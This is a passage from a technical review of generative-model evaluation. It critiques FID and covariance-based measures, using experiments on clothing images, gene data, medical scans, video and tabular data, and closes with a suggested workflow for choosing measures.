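| D divided by the eigengap (7.70) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Divergence between correlation matrices | 3.13 | 0.21 |
| Median KS distance over the 50 components | 0.090 | 0.020 |

Sampling error can't explain either gap. Riasat concludes that both measures are accurate but capture different properties, and that someone who relied on FID would choose the VAE and then get wrong answers from a regression or a PCA. That conclusion mostly holds up. Riasat also calls this the generic outcome whenever a generator is optimised for appearance at the expense of covariance, but a single pair of generators, particularly this one, can't show that.

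### The Gaussian wins by construction

The Gaussian samples from the measured covariance, so its divergence must be zero apart from sampling error. Principal components are uncorrelated in the data used to compute them, so the real data's correlation matrix is the identity. In 60,000 samples of independent variables, chance produces correlations of about 1/√60,000 ≈ 0.004. The matrix has 2,450 off-diagonal entries, so chance alone gives a divergence of about √2,450 × 0.004 ≈ 0.20, which accounts for nearly all of the Gaussian's reported 0.21.

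The Gaussian, which Riasat describes as a structure-preserving baseline, preserves the linear relations between pixels, which follow from the variances along the components. But its coordinates in this test are uncorrelated, and a Gaussian draws uncorrelated coordinates independently. In these coordinates it therefore closely resembles the table of independent columns, which was nearly useless for training a classifier.

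The real coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent. Fashion-MNIST contains ten kinds of item, such as trousers, bags and ankle boots, and each kind has its own typical combinations of coordinates. A Gaussian has a single peak at the average of all the items, so many of its samples probably look like something between a boot and a shirt. FID evidently detects this mismatch, which covariance divergence can't detect.

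FID passed the noise images that Chen optimised because they matched the feature statistics of real photographs, just as covariance divergence passes Riasat's Gaussian. Chen's broader test, which combines six statistics based on the similarities between individual samples, rejected the noise. The noise scored 17.2 and held-out photographs scored 0.86, and none of 499 random reshufflings of the labels scored as high as the noise. The same kind of test in the 50 coordinates would very likely reject the Gaussian.

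The experiment is also weak evidence for Riasat's main thesis, that checks on marginal distributions miss errors in dependence. The KS distances are small for both generators, as Riasat emphasises, but the VAE's is 4.5 times the Gaussian's. With 60,000 samples per set, any distance above about 0.008 is statistically significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who looked only at marginal distributions would have ranked the two generators in the same order as covariance divergence does.

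### How wrong the VAE's relations are

Riasat regressed the first principal component on components 2 to 10 and reports that the VAE reversed the signs of several coefficients. These reversals are meaningless because the real components are uncorrelated, so the true coefficients are zero. The values computed from the real images lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and their signs come from rounding error. Riasat counts no reversals for the Gaussian, although about half of its nine coefficients should also have reversed by chance, so the count presumably excludes small coefficients.

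The VAE's coefficients are much larger in magnitude, ranging from −0.35 to 0.66, compared with −0.030 to 0.013 for the Gaussian. An analyst working from the VAE's images would find relations between components that are unrelated in the real images.

If each slope comes from a separate regression, the largest, 0.66, probably reflects a correlation of 0.3 or less. It can't belong to the second component, which has a variance of 12.11, because the covariance would then be about 8 and this error alone would make D at least 11.3. For the third component, which has a variance of 4.11, a slope of 0.66 means a covariance of 2.7. The first component's variance is 19.81, so the correlation is 2.7/√(4.11 × 19.81) ≈ 0.30. Later components have smaller variances, so the same slope would mean a weaker correlation. An error of this size is obvious in 60,000 images, but it is much smaller than turning a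 correlation of 0.8 into −0.8.

The principal directions of the real and generated data also differ. The table gives the sine of the largest angle between the real and generated subspaces when an analysis keeps the first r components, with the angle in brackets.

| Components kept (r) | VAE | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 (11°) | 0.005 (0.3°) |
| 2 | 0.127 (7°) | 0.009 (0.5°) |
| 3 | 0.690 (44°) | 0.024 (1.4°) |
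| 5 | 0.482 (29°) | 0.040 (2.3°) |
| 10 | 0.439 (26°) | 0.028 (1.6°) |

Riasat counts the VAE as stable for r = 1, but the Davis–Kahan bound is uninformative at a ratio of 0.64, so it does not guarantee the 11° angle Riasat measured.

The jump at r = 3 occurs because the third and fourth eigenvalues, 4.11 and 3.38, are close. With an eigengap of only 0.73, a modest error in the covariance can mix the two directions. If the third direction turned 44° towards the fourth, the first three components computed from the VAE's images would capture only about 1% less of the real images' variance than the real images' own first three. That loss would hardly matter for compression, but it would be a mistake to interpret the third component as a single direction of the real data, because it would be a blend of the third and fourth.

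### Data space and feature space

FID and Riasat's test rank the generators in opposite order because they compare covariances in different spaces. Half of the FID formula compares covariance matrices of Inception features, while Riasat's test compares covariances of pixel components. If someone applied the Fréchet formula to the 50 pixel coordinates, the Gaussian would score almost zero and beat the VAE there as well.

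A one-variable example shows how moving from data space to feature space can reverse a ranking. Suppose the real data x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One generator samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other produces only −1 and +1, with +1 80% of the time. Let the feature network compute a single feature, x².

| | Variance of x | Covariance divergence on x | Mean of x² | Variance of x² | Fréchet distance on x² |
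|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Normal distribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% at +1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The normal distribution has the right variance but produces values that never occur in the data, and squaring turns this error into a difference in variance. The other generator produces only values that do occur but in the wrong proportions, an error that squaring hides completely. Inception's features are also nonlinear functions of the pixels, though far more complicated than squaring, so their means and covariances can depend on aspects of the pictures that pixel covariances leave out, such as whether the edges form a sleeve. The network can also discard differences that show up clearly in the pixel covariances.

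Neither space is obviously the right one for Fashion-MNIST. Inception was trained on colour photographs, and an evaluator has to enlarge these grey pictures more than tenfold along each side to fit it. Few people would run a regression on the principal components of clothing pictures, whose values change when a shirt moves two pixels. The VAE's FID of 72.02 isn't good either. The safest reading is that the VAE's pictures are closer to real clothing than the Gaussian's, but the Gaussian matches the real linear pixel statistics better.

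### Genes in breast tumours

In gene data, the columns are the variables that researchers want to relate, so covariance divergence is directly relevant to how they use the data. Riasat took 1,111 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and kept the 100 genes that varied most. Two simulators produced the synthetic data. Riasat describes Splatter as fitting a distribution for each gene without modelling how genes vary together. Poisson thinning randomly discards part of each real count, so its output is a noisier copy of the same patients' data.

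| Measure | Splatter | Poisson thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance divergence D | 249.79 | 88.35 |
| D divided by the eigengap (121.67) | 2.05 | 0.73 |
| Sine of the largest angle, r = 1 | 0.999 | 0.210 |
| Sine of the largest angle, r = 3 | 0.994 | 0.409 |
| Sine of the largest angle, r = 10 | 0.998 | 0.958 |
| Median KS distance | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| MMD | 0.338 | 0.09 |

Riasat's tables give the ratio for Poisson thinning as 1.53, but 88.35/121.67 is 0.73, a value that also appears in one of the paper's captions. The paper classes thinning as unstable based on 1.53, while 0.73 would make it stable under the paper's own threshold of 1. Both ratios are above 0.5, where the bound gives no information, so only the measured angles can show whether thinning is stable.

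Splatter's first component is almost at right angles to the real one (87°), and thinning's is off by 12°. With ten components, even thinning's angle is 73°, which means that at least one real direction is almost entirely lost. An analyst who planned to use ten components couldn't rely on either data set.

This comparison shows more clearly than Fashion-MNIST that marginal distributions can look alike while relations differ. The KS distances are nearly equal, but the principal directions differ. The sign reversals are also more informative here, because nothing forces the real coefficients to be zero. When Riasat regressed one gene on each of nine others, at least five signs were reversed in Splatter's data and at most two in the thinned data. Splatter did no better than a generator with no relations between genes, which would reverse about half the signs by chance.

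The comparison is still uneven because thinning keeps the relations by keeping the patients, while Splatter is not designed to model those relations. Covariance divergence can detect a complete loss of dependence, but this is an easy case, and the MMD, the kernel distance behind CMMD, detects it too. The two MMD values, 0.338 and 0.09, differ by a factor of nearly 4, compared with 2.8 for D, although Riasat calls the MMD's separation shallow. The better argument for D is still its link to errors in a regression or a PCA.

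### The Alzheimer's data

Riasat presents a third test as a stress test rather than a precise measurement. It uses 50 genes measured in 113 brain-cell samples from people with Alzheimer's disease and controls. The synthetic data comes from a Gaussian that, according to the paper, has the right means and variances but no covariances. Yet the ratio of D to the eigengap is 0.18 (49.35 against 279.87), well inside the stable range, and the sine for the first component is 0.07. Judged by this ratio alone, the generator would pass even though it has destroyed every relation between the genes. This can happen when a single gene has a very large variance, because the first component is then mostly that gene and keeps its direction without any covariances. With five components, the sine is 1.00.

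The numbers may not be right, however, so it is best to give this test no weight. Riasat gives the divergence between the correlation matrices as 3.69. With 113 samples and 50 genes, chance correlations alone should make it about √(2,450/112) ≈ 4.7, even if the real genes were unrelated. Either the Gaussian included some covariances or one of the figures is wrong. The bootstrap interval for D, from 63.94 to 158.51, also doesn't contain the measured value of 49.35.

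### Does the diagonal posterior cause the VAE's errors?

Riasat attributes the VAE's covariance errors to its diagonal posterior, arguing that the generated data loses its correlations because the encoder can't express correlations between latent variables for a given image. Riasat calls this failure dependence collapse and illustrates it by taking two variables with a correlation of 0.8 and setting the generated correlation to 0. This example assumes the collapse instead of deriving it from how a VAE works.

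The paper itself qualifies the claim. Over the whole data set, the covariance of the codes is

Cov(z) = average of diag(σ²(x)) + Cov(μ(x)).

The first part is diagonal, but the second is the covariance of the encoder's means across images, which can have nonzero off-diagonal entries. Riasat accepts that the diagonal posterior therefore doesn't mathematically remove covariance from the data, and that the decoder can in principle compensate. The remaining claim, that VAEs tend not to compensate, is empirical. But elsewhere the paper presents the size of the missing latent covariances as a lower bound on D, which doesn't follow.

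Even fully independent latent variables can produce strongly correlated data, because the decoder mixes them. Take two independent standard normal variables z₁ and z₂ and the decoder

x₁ = 0.949 z₁ + 0.316 z₂

x₂ = 0.949 z₁ − 0.316 z₂.

Both outputs have variance 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so this decoder reproduces the correlation that Riasat's illustration removes.

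A diagonal posterior doesn't stop a VAE from learning such a decoder. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that a VAE with linear networks and a diagonal posterior can reach the best solution of probabilistic PCA, a model that describes the data by its leading principal components plus equal noise in every direction. The diagonal form even helps by aligning the latent variables with the individual components. With 50 latent variables, that solution has the right variances along the 50 leading components and no correlations between them. A linear VAE trained to its optimum should therefore score about as well as the Gaussian on Riasat's covariance test, if its samples include the noise.

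The Fashion-MNIST numbers don't look like a collapse either. In the coordinates Riasat used, the real covariances are already zero, so the VAE had none to erase, and its error consists partly of correlations it added. Riasat also reports the RV coefficient, which is 1 when two covariance matrices are proportional. It is 0.984 for the VAE and 0.299 for Splatter, which does ignore relations.

There is a better argument for Riasat's side when the decoder is nonlinear. Sorrenson and colleagues show that the true posterior for a code is approximately Gaussian with covariance

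( I + JᵀJ/σ² )⁻¹,

where J holds the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to each latent variable and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. If training forces the posterior to be diagonal, JᵀJ has to be approximately diagonal too. This means that changing one latent variable must alter the picture in a direction at right angles to the change produced by any other. The linear decoder above satisfies this, since (0.949, 0.949) and (0.316, −0.316) are perpendicular.

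The condition can be impossible to meet on a curved surface. With two latent variables, suitable coordinates always exist, at least locally, but with three or more, the perpendicular directions may twist around each other so that no coordinate system follows them everywhere. A VAE with a diagonal posterior can't represent data on such a surface well. This restriction concerns the shape of the surface and need not appear as missing covariance.

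Experiments with richer posteriors also support this. Sorrenson and colleagues found that a full covariance substantially improved the likelihood their models assigned to images. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports that a full-covariance version matched or beat diagonal ones of similar size on data sets including Fashion-MNIST, with the largest gains in calibration and clustering. *Beyond Mean-Field* links the latent variables in a tree of pairwise relations. When the latent variables depend on each other, this gives tighter bounds on the likelihood than a diagonal posterior, also on Fashion-MNIST. However, a model can improve in likelihood, calibration and clustering without getting the covariance of its generated samples right.

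Another possible explanation is a mismatch between training and generation. The decoder is trained on codes from the encoder, but it generates new images from codes drawn from the prior. If the two distributions differ, the decoder receives codes, or combinations of codes, that were rare in training. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) describes a remedy in which a second VAE is trained on the codes of the first, so that new codes come from the distribution the decoder was trained on. In *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019), this lowered the FID on celebrity faces from 63 to 34, with the same encoder and decoder architecture and no tuning. The second VAE was small, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

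*Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) likewise found that models trained to match the overall distribution of codes to the prior generally did better than standard VAEs. It also found that, on handwritten digits, 4 of the standard VAE's 16 latent variables had collapsed, meaning they no longer carried information about the image. Riasat's VAE could have either problem, and 30 passes of training may have been too few. These two studies show that standard VAEs have other serious faults, but because they measured FID, they don't show that those faults caused the covariance error on Fashion-MNIST.

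To separate the explanations, one could train the same VAE on Fashion-MNIST with a diagonal and with a full-covariance posterior, then generate from each with codes from the prior and with codes from a second VAE. D should fall with the full-covariance posterior if the diagonal one is the cause, or when the source of the codes changes if the cause is the mismatch in codes. Nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of Riasat's original comparison.

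## Medical images, scientific data and video: checking the structure the use depends on

Generated medical scans usually have a practical use, such as training a program to detect a disease or outline a tumour. An evaluator can therefore measure whether the scans help with that task and compare the result with FID. There was no such way to tell which generator's errors mattered more in Riasat's test, because its clothing pictures have no practical use.

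### Retinal images

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* for fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye in colour, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

The fundus training set had 2,616 photographs with signs of glaucoma that call for a referral and 78,537 without. Wu and colleagues added 75,921 generated glaucoma photographs to make the classes equal in size. They trained two standard classifiers on the mixture and computed the F1 score for glaucoma on real test photographs. Trained without the generated images, the classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.64.

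To get generators of different quality, they saved ten versions of StyleGAN3 during training and ran Medfusion, a diffusion model for medical images, with seven step counts. For OCT, they had only 50 real scans for training and 50 for testing. A diffusion model generated 200 scans to match given layer outlines, so every scan came with its annotation. Two networks then learned to outline the layers. Their Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two areas.

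The table uses Kendall's τ to compare the ranking by FID with the ranking by task score. Since lower FIDs and higher task scores are better, τ would be −1 if FID predicted the task ranking perfectly.

| Generator | Versions | FID, worst to best | τ between FID and task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, fundus | 10 | 175.99 to 17.30 | +0.69 |
| Medfusion, fundus | 7 | 148.82 to 67.76 | −0.24 |
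| Diffusion model, OCT | 7 | 212.67 to 126.42 | −0.14 |

For StyleGAN3, FID was misleading. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.69 means that the version with the better FID produced the worse classifier in 38 of them.

The six other scores that Wu and colleagues computed did no better. They included KID, CMMD and a Fréchet distance on features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. For StyleGAN3, every τ was between 0.64 and 0.69. A specialised feature network therefore does not guarantee a useful score. Wu and colleagues also cite Woodland and colleagues, who found that features learned from radiology images agreed less well with human judgments of realism than ImageNet features did.

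It is unclear why better-looking photographs made worse training data. Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: a lack of variety, too few difficult cases and labels that don't quite fit the images. Another possible reason is that all the added photographs had the glaucoma label, so a classifier could learn to recognise generated images instead of the disease. Obvious fakes might then do little harm, because no real photograph resembles them, while more realistic ones could make the classifier mislabel real photographs. Adding generated healthy photographs as well would test this.

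The diffusion results are weaker evidence against FID. With seven versions, τ must reach about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a moderate correlation. The three Medfusion versions with the most steps also have almost the same FID (67.76 to 68.91), so their order is largely due to chance.

### Training on synthetic data, testing on real data

The usual form of this test has four steps:

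1. Set aside real test data that neither the generator nor the task model will use.
2. Train the task model on generated data, either alone or mixed with real data.
3. Train the same kind of model on real data only.
4. Score both models on the real test data.

Training a model on generated data alone shows whether that data can replace real data, for example when privacy rules prevent sharing. Adding generated data to the real training set shows whether it improves the model.

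The reverse test, training on real data and testing on generated data, takes much less compute, but it checks whether the generated data matches its labels rather than how varied it is. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised glaucoma in 93.2% of StyleGAN3's images, which suggests most of the labels were right. But a generator that repeated one typical glaucoma photograph could score 100%.

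The test's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Wu and colleagues trained two task models for each of 24 generator versions, or 48 training runs in total. The test also needs labelled data, and its result applies only to the chosen task. A good score for outlining tumours, for example, doesn't show that the tumours have realistic texture.

In *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity*, Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues (2026) had to train even more networks to get a stable answer. They painted artificial kidney tumours into 160 healthy CT scans, each a stack of slices. One method drew every slice separately, a second took the two previous slices into account, and a third generated the whole volume at once. The table shows results for a network trained to outline tumours on only four real tumour scans, either alone or together with the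 scans containing artificial tumours.

| Training data | FID of the tumour region | Average change between neighbouring slices | Dice score | Healthy scans with a false tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | – | 0.844 | 16.4% |
| Real + separate slices | 66.7 | 22.3 | 0.774 | 17.3% |
| Real + slices drawn in sequence | 66.0 | 6.0 | 0.855 | 3.0% |
| Real + whole volumes | 80.8 | 6.2 | 0.819 | 2.2% |

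The first two methods have equal FID scores, and the third has the worst. But tumours from the first method, which draws them slice by slice, made the network worse, while tumours from the other two removed most of the false alarms. FID missed this difference because Sedykh and colleagues computed it on single slices, each of which looks plausible by itself. Brightness in the tumour region jumps almost four times as much from slice to slice with the first method as with the other two. Computing FID on images cut at right angles to the slices would probably have revealed the jumps.

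The slice-to-slice measure needs a value from real tumours for comparison, because a tumour that never changed would score 0.

The result also depended heavily on which four real scans the network was trained on. With slices drawn in sequence, the Dice score ranged from 0.733 to 0.923 over ten random choices of scans, a wider range than the gap between any two methods. Sedykh and colleagues therefore trained 600 networks, five for each combination of ten choices of scans, three amounts of real data and four training sets.

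### Images that must obey known rules

An evaluator who has no task, or cannot train so many networks, can check structure directly. This is easiest when the real images follow exact rules. In *Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues (2023) built such images and trained a diffusion model and StyleGAN2 on them.

In one set, each image was an 8-by-8 grid of letters with fixed counts, such as 24 Hs and one V. Every X had a Y to its right, and every K, V or W had a Z above it. FID was 0.1 for the diffusion model and 6.7 for StyleGAN2. Out of 10,000 images with readable letters, 9,852 from the diffusion model had exactly the right counts, compared with 8 from StyleGAN2. FID ranked the models in the same order as the letter counts, but StyleGAN2's score of 6.7 would be considered good on many data sets, even though almost all of its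 images had the wrong counts.

The strictness of the check matters too. About 99% of the images from both generators passed a chi-squared test, which checks whether the counts in an image differ from the expected ones by more than chance would explain. That test is suitable for random counts, but these counts were supposed to be exact.

Another set had eight fixed patterns of bright tiles and 24 positions where a bright tile never occurred. The diffusion model again had a much better FID than StyleGAN2, 5.7 against 25.7. Yet it put bright tiles in forbidden positions in 0.1% of its images, and StyleGAN2 never did. An error in one image out of a thousand hardly changes a mean or a covariance, so FID probably won't reveal it, though a single misplaced organ could matter in a medical image.

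In a third set, every image had exactly 16, 32, 48 or 64 cells. Both generators also produced images with counts in between, and the diffusion model, whose FID was 1.5, produced some with about 80 cells.

### Breast anatomy

Deshpande and colleagues then used simulated breast images, which have realistic anatomy but known tissue types. They extracted measurements from every image, reduced them to ten principal components and computed how similar random pairs of images were. The KS distances in the table compare the similarities of real–real pairs with those of real–generated pairs. Lower is better in every row.

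| Measure | Diffusion model | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| KS distance, texture | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| KS distance, shape of tissue regions | 0.049 | 0.28 |
| KS distance, ligament network | 0.006 | 0.19 |
| KS distance, ratio of fat to glandular tissue | 0.23 | 0.11 |

FID agrees with three of the four anatomical measures. The exception is the ratio of fat to glandular tissue, which determines breast density, so StyleGAN2 might be the better choice for studying density.

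The ligament score is excellent, but it summarizes only ten components and misses a visible fault. When people without medical training looked at 200 images from each source, they found major breaks in the ligaments in one in six training images and one in three images from the diffusion model.

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) used the same kind of simulated images for a competition in 2023. Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues (2024), in *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling*, describe the results. Competitors trained on about 108,000 images and submitted 10,000 generated ones. The organisers first excluded entries with a FID above 30 or with copied training images. They then ranked the rest on more than 3,400 measurements of six kinds:

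- texture, which describes how the grey levels of nearby pixels relate;
- morphology, such as the area and outline of each tissue region;
- the skeleton of the ligaments, including how many disconnected pieces it has;
- fractal measures of how tissue and gaps fill the image at different scales;
- image moments, which describe where the brightness lies and how it spreads;
- the ratio of fat to glandular tissue.

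FID worked as a first filter. Three of the 12 entries scored above 30, and their images were visibly unrealistic. Among the remaining nine, the FID ranking correlated poorly with the final ranking.

The final ranking also hides differences between the rankings on individual features. The winner, a diffusion model, came first on morphology, skeleton and moments but eighth of nine on texture. Across all nine entries, the final ranking has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the moments ranking but only 0.18 with the texture ranking. The texture ranking is therefore a better guide for a researcher who needs realistic texture, and the entry placed second overall came first on it.

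The organisers found some faults only by looking for them. All nine entries had broken or fading ligaments. In two entries, nearly half the images were flipped, probably because the competitors had rotated images during training. The second-placed entry had exactly the right share of each of the four breast types, according to a classifier, but its coverage of real fatty breasts was close to 0.

One of the organisers' simplest checks was to average all the generated images. In the training data, no tissue type favours a particular position, so the average image is nearly uniform inside the breast. In seven of the nine entries, the average image showed distinct structures, which means the generator kept putting the same tissue in the same place.

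These measurements suit images with ligaments and may be useless for others. The organisers don't claim that the measurements capture everything a diagnosis needs, and they recommend testing many statistics that matter in the relevant field.

### Finding out which errors a medical score detects

Before relying on a score for medical scans, an evaluator can damage some real scans and check whether the score changes. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) did this for lung CT and chest X-rays in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*. Their changes included shifting brightness, deforming organs, breaking the continuity between slices, removing certain kinds of cases and inserting copies, usually at four levels of severity.

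For each kind of damage, they scored the damaged images and the same images without damage against one real reference set. They counted the damage as detected only if

- the score got worse in the median of the repeated runs;
- the 95% interval for that change excluded zero;
- the change was larger than the normal variation between sets of undamaged scans.

No score detected every failure across the 233 settings, and which failures a score detected depended on the feature network. Adding a second score to FID sometimes helped predict how severe the damage was. For deformed chest X-rays, it helped to add a test of how well a simple classifier separates real from altered images, although Seyfarth and colleagues chose that example after seeing the results.

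Real scans also provide a baseline for judging a generator's FID, since FIDs for medical images can be far from those familiar from photographs. For slices of brain MRI, *MedForj* (2025) reports a FID of about 9.9 between two sets of real scans and 13.27 for one of its better generators. Someone who expected scores below 4, as with photographs, might therefore reject even the real scans.

Image scores and anatomical plausibility sometimes agree. In *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025), the proposed brain MRI generator had better FID and MMD scores than the models it was compared with, and it also produced the most plausible anatomy in most brain regions.

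### Video

A video made of good frames can still be wrong, as can a CT volume made of good slices. The standard score for video, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. A network can often recognise an action from a single frame. For example, a saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone".

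In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD), Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested whether FVD detects flicker. They warped or blurred real videos, applying the same distortion to every frame in a "steady" version and a different distortion of equal strength to each frame in a "flickering" version. FID on the separate frames was almost the same for both, so any increase in FVD from the steady to the flickering version comes from the motion.

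| Videos | Frame FID, steady | Frame FID, flickering | FVD, steady | FVD, flickering | Increase in FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 133.15 | 133.69 | 1,460 | 1,705 | 16.8% |
| Time-lapse skies | 79.11 | 79.35 | 211 | 286 | 35.7% |
| Faces | 80.42 | 79.57 | 354 | 367 | 3.6% |

FVD rises, but very little for faces. With warped frames, it rose about five times as much when Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos.

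They also removed motion by repeating the first frame of each generated video 16 times. For skies generated by a GAN called DIGAN, this raised FVD from 157 to 231, so FVD did detect the loss of motion. But when they selected the 2,048 of 16,384 frozen videos that lowered FVD most, it fell to 116, better than the 157 for moving videos. With VideoMAE-v2 features, the selected frozen videos scored 363, far worse than the 175 for moving ones.

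This trick works more easily on skies because they change slowly. For human actions, the selected frozen videos still had a worse FVD than DIGAN's moving ones (716 against 562). The selection also targets FVD directly, as in the earlier experiment with weighted faces, so ordinary generators may not benefit as much.

FVD can give an ordinary generator a better score even when its motion is worse. Ge and colleagues compared StyleGAN-V, which produced natural sky motion over 128 frames, with a variant whose motion collapsed into repeating patterns. The variant's FVD was better (173 against 191). Using VideoMAE-v2 features gave the correct order, with 333 for the original and 617 for the variant. FVD also ranked them correctly on 16-frame clips. Earlier studies cited by Ge and colleagues found FVD, much like FID, reliable for monitoring training and tuning settings.

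Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain the weak response to flicker by splitting the distance into directions. If turning one Gaussian into the other with the least movement takes a point x to T(x), the part of the distance along a direction w of length 1 is

FD(w) = average of ( w · (x − T(x)) )².

These parts add up to the whole distance over a full set of perpendicular directions, as in the earlier example with two correlated variables.

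With I3D features, the directions associated with appearance account for more of the flickering videos' distance than those associated with flicker, and the reverse is true with VideoMAE-v2 features. An evaluator who only wants to detect flicker can also measure the average change between neighbouring frames, as Sedykh and colleagues did with slices, and compare it with the average for real videos.

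The same method can correct a wrong explanation for a poor score. Protein FID compares generated protein structures with real ones, using features from a protein model. Lee and Kim found that most of one generator's distance from real proteins lies along a single direction associated with how regular the structure is. The direction separating beta sheets from alpha helices, two common types of fold, accounts for little of the distance, although researchers had attributed part of the poor score to missing beta sheets. Adding beta sheets alone would probably not fix the score.

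### Tables that must follow a law

When physical laws relate a table's columns, they give an exact structure to check. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) gives an example in which each row describes two balls by their density, volumes, masses, distance apart and the gravitational forces on one of them. Mass must equal density times volume, and the force between the balls must be proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance.

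SMOTE, an old method that creates new rows by mixing neighbouring real ones, violates most of these laws. For example, suppose one ball has density 1, volume 1 and mass 1, and another has density 3, volume 3 and mass 9. The row halfway between them has density 2, volume 2 and mass 5, but the mass should be 4. Every value is within the normal range, so checking each column separately would not reveal the error. When the law is known, the evaluator can put each row into the formula and measure the error.

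Most tables have no known formula, but experts may know which variables influence which. This knowledge implies that some variables are conditionally independent. For example, once you know the masses and the distance, also knowing the density doesn't help you predict the force between the balls. Jiang and colleagues test such independence statements on the generated rows and compute the share that hold.

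If even that knowledge is missing, they train models on the generated rows to predict each column from all the others, and test them on real rows. For a column of categories,

utility = accuracy after training on generated rows / accuracy after training on real rows.

For numerical columns, utility is the prediction error after training on real rows divided by the error after training on generated rows, so higher is still better. Local utility covers only the column a user wants to predict, which is the usual test on real data. Global utility is the average over all columns.

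The table shows scores for four of the 13 generators on six data sets with known causal structure. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the scores before averaging them, so the averages are more useful for ranking generators than for judging the size of an error. Precision and recall here are variants of the scores described earlier, and higher is better for every score in the table.

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Local utility | Independence statements, all columns | Global utility |
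|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| CTGAN | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TabDDPM | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| TabSyn | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

SMOTE has the highest recall and local utility of all 13 generators but preserves relatively little of the overall structure. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, is almost the opposite. TabSyn, which also uses diffusion, does fairly well on both kinds of utility despite its lower precision and recall. Across the generators, the rank correlation with the independence tests is 0.84 for global utility and 0.14 for local utility.

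SMOTE is a reasonable choice if the rows are needed only to train a classifier for one known target and privacy doesn't matter. TabDDPM or TabSyn is better for a table that other researchers will explore with their own questions. Measuring global utility requires training models for every column, but Jiang and colleagues found that three untuned predictors ranked the generators much as nine tuned ones did. Global utility doesn't detect copying, since the real training rows themselves score 0.99.

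## Choosing a set of measures and reporting the result

SMOTE is a good generator for training one classifier and a poor one for exploring a table, so no single score could rank it correctly for both purposes. An evaluator has to settle what the data is for before deciding what to compute. A workable order is:

1. Write down the intended use and the errors that would spoil it. A sixth finger spoils an advertisement, and a reversed correlation spoils a regression.
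2. Choose a measure for each of those errors, and set a limit on how large the error may be.
3. Score real data against other real data, with the same sample size, software and settings as for the generator.
4. Train each generator several times with different seeds and score every run.
5. Look at random samples, and at the ones that a score marks as worst.
6. Carry out the intended task, or a small version of it, and test the result on real data.

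The table gives a starting point for the second step.

| Error that would spoil the use | Measure to start with |
|---|---|
| Malformed objects | Count of faults in random samples, mixed with real ones |
| Missing kinds of sample | Coverage, and the share of each class |
| Right kinds in the wrong proportions | Share of each class or attribute |
| Wrong relation between two variables | Covariance divergence, and the planned regression |
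| Wrong joint extremes | Share of rows with both variables in their top 5% |
| Wrong relation among several variables | Boosted trees that separate real rows from generated ones |
| Jumps between frames or slices | Average change between neighbours, compared with real data |
| Copied training data | Distance to the nearest training sample, compared with held-out real data |

The limits and the real-data baseline matter because most scores can't show whether a generator is good enough. Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current fidelity and diversity scores can only be used to compare generators. When several measures suit the purpose, they advise computing all of them and checking whether the results agree.

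Extra training runs narrow the margin that Dufour and colleagues derived. For the difference between two FIDs near 15, the margin falls from about ±0.5 with one run per model to ±0.31 with three. Reporting only the best of several runs is worse than training once and reporting that run. Dufour and colleagues trained their largest model about 20 times and found that the luckiest run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. Someone who reported only the luckiest run could claim to have halved the number of training steps without having changed the method.

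Inspection has its own sample-size problem. If 300 random images show no fault, the true fault rate could still be about 1%.

### Which measure detects which error

Chen compared the power of ZID, the test that rejected the optimised noise images, with that of 12 existing measures. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. At the usual 5% significance level, a test reports a difference in about 5% of comparisons where there is none, so a power of 0.05 is no better than guessing.

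For each trial, Chen drew two separate sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced their Inception features to 128 principal components, changed the second set in one way, and ran every test. There were 300 trials for each kind of change. Chen also used FID as a test, with a p-value from random relabelling. The table shows the most powerful of the 13 measures for each change, and ZID's power in a repeat run.

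| Change to the second set | Most powerful measure | Its power | ZID, repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: all points shift in one direction | KID | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dispersion: the points spread more or less widely | PERMDISP | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Linear dependence between features | FID | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear dependence between features | ZID | 0.97 | 0.98 |
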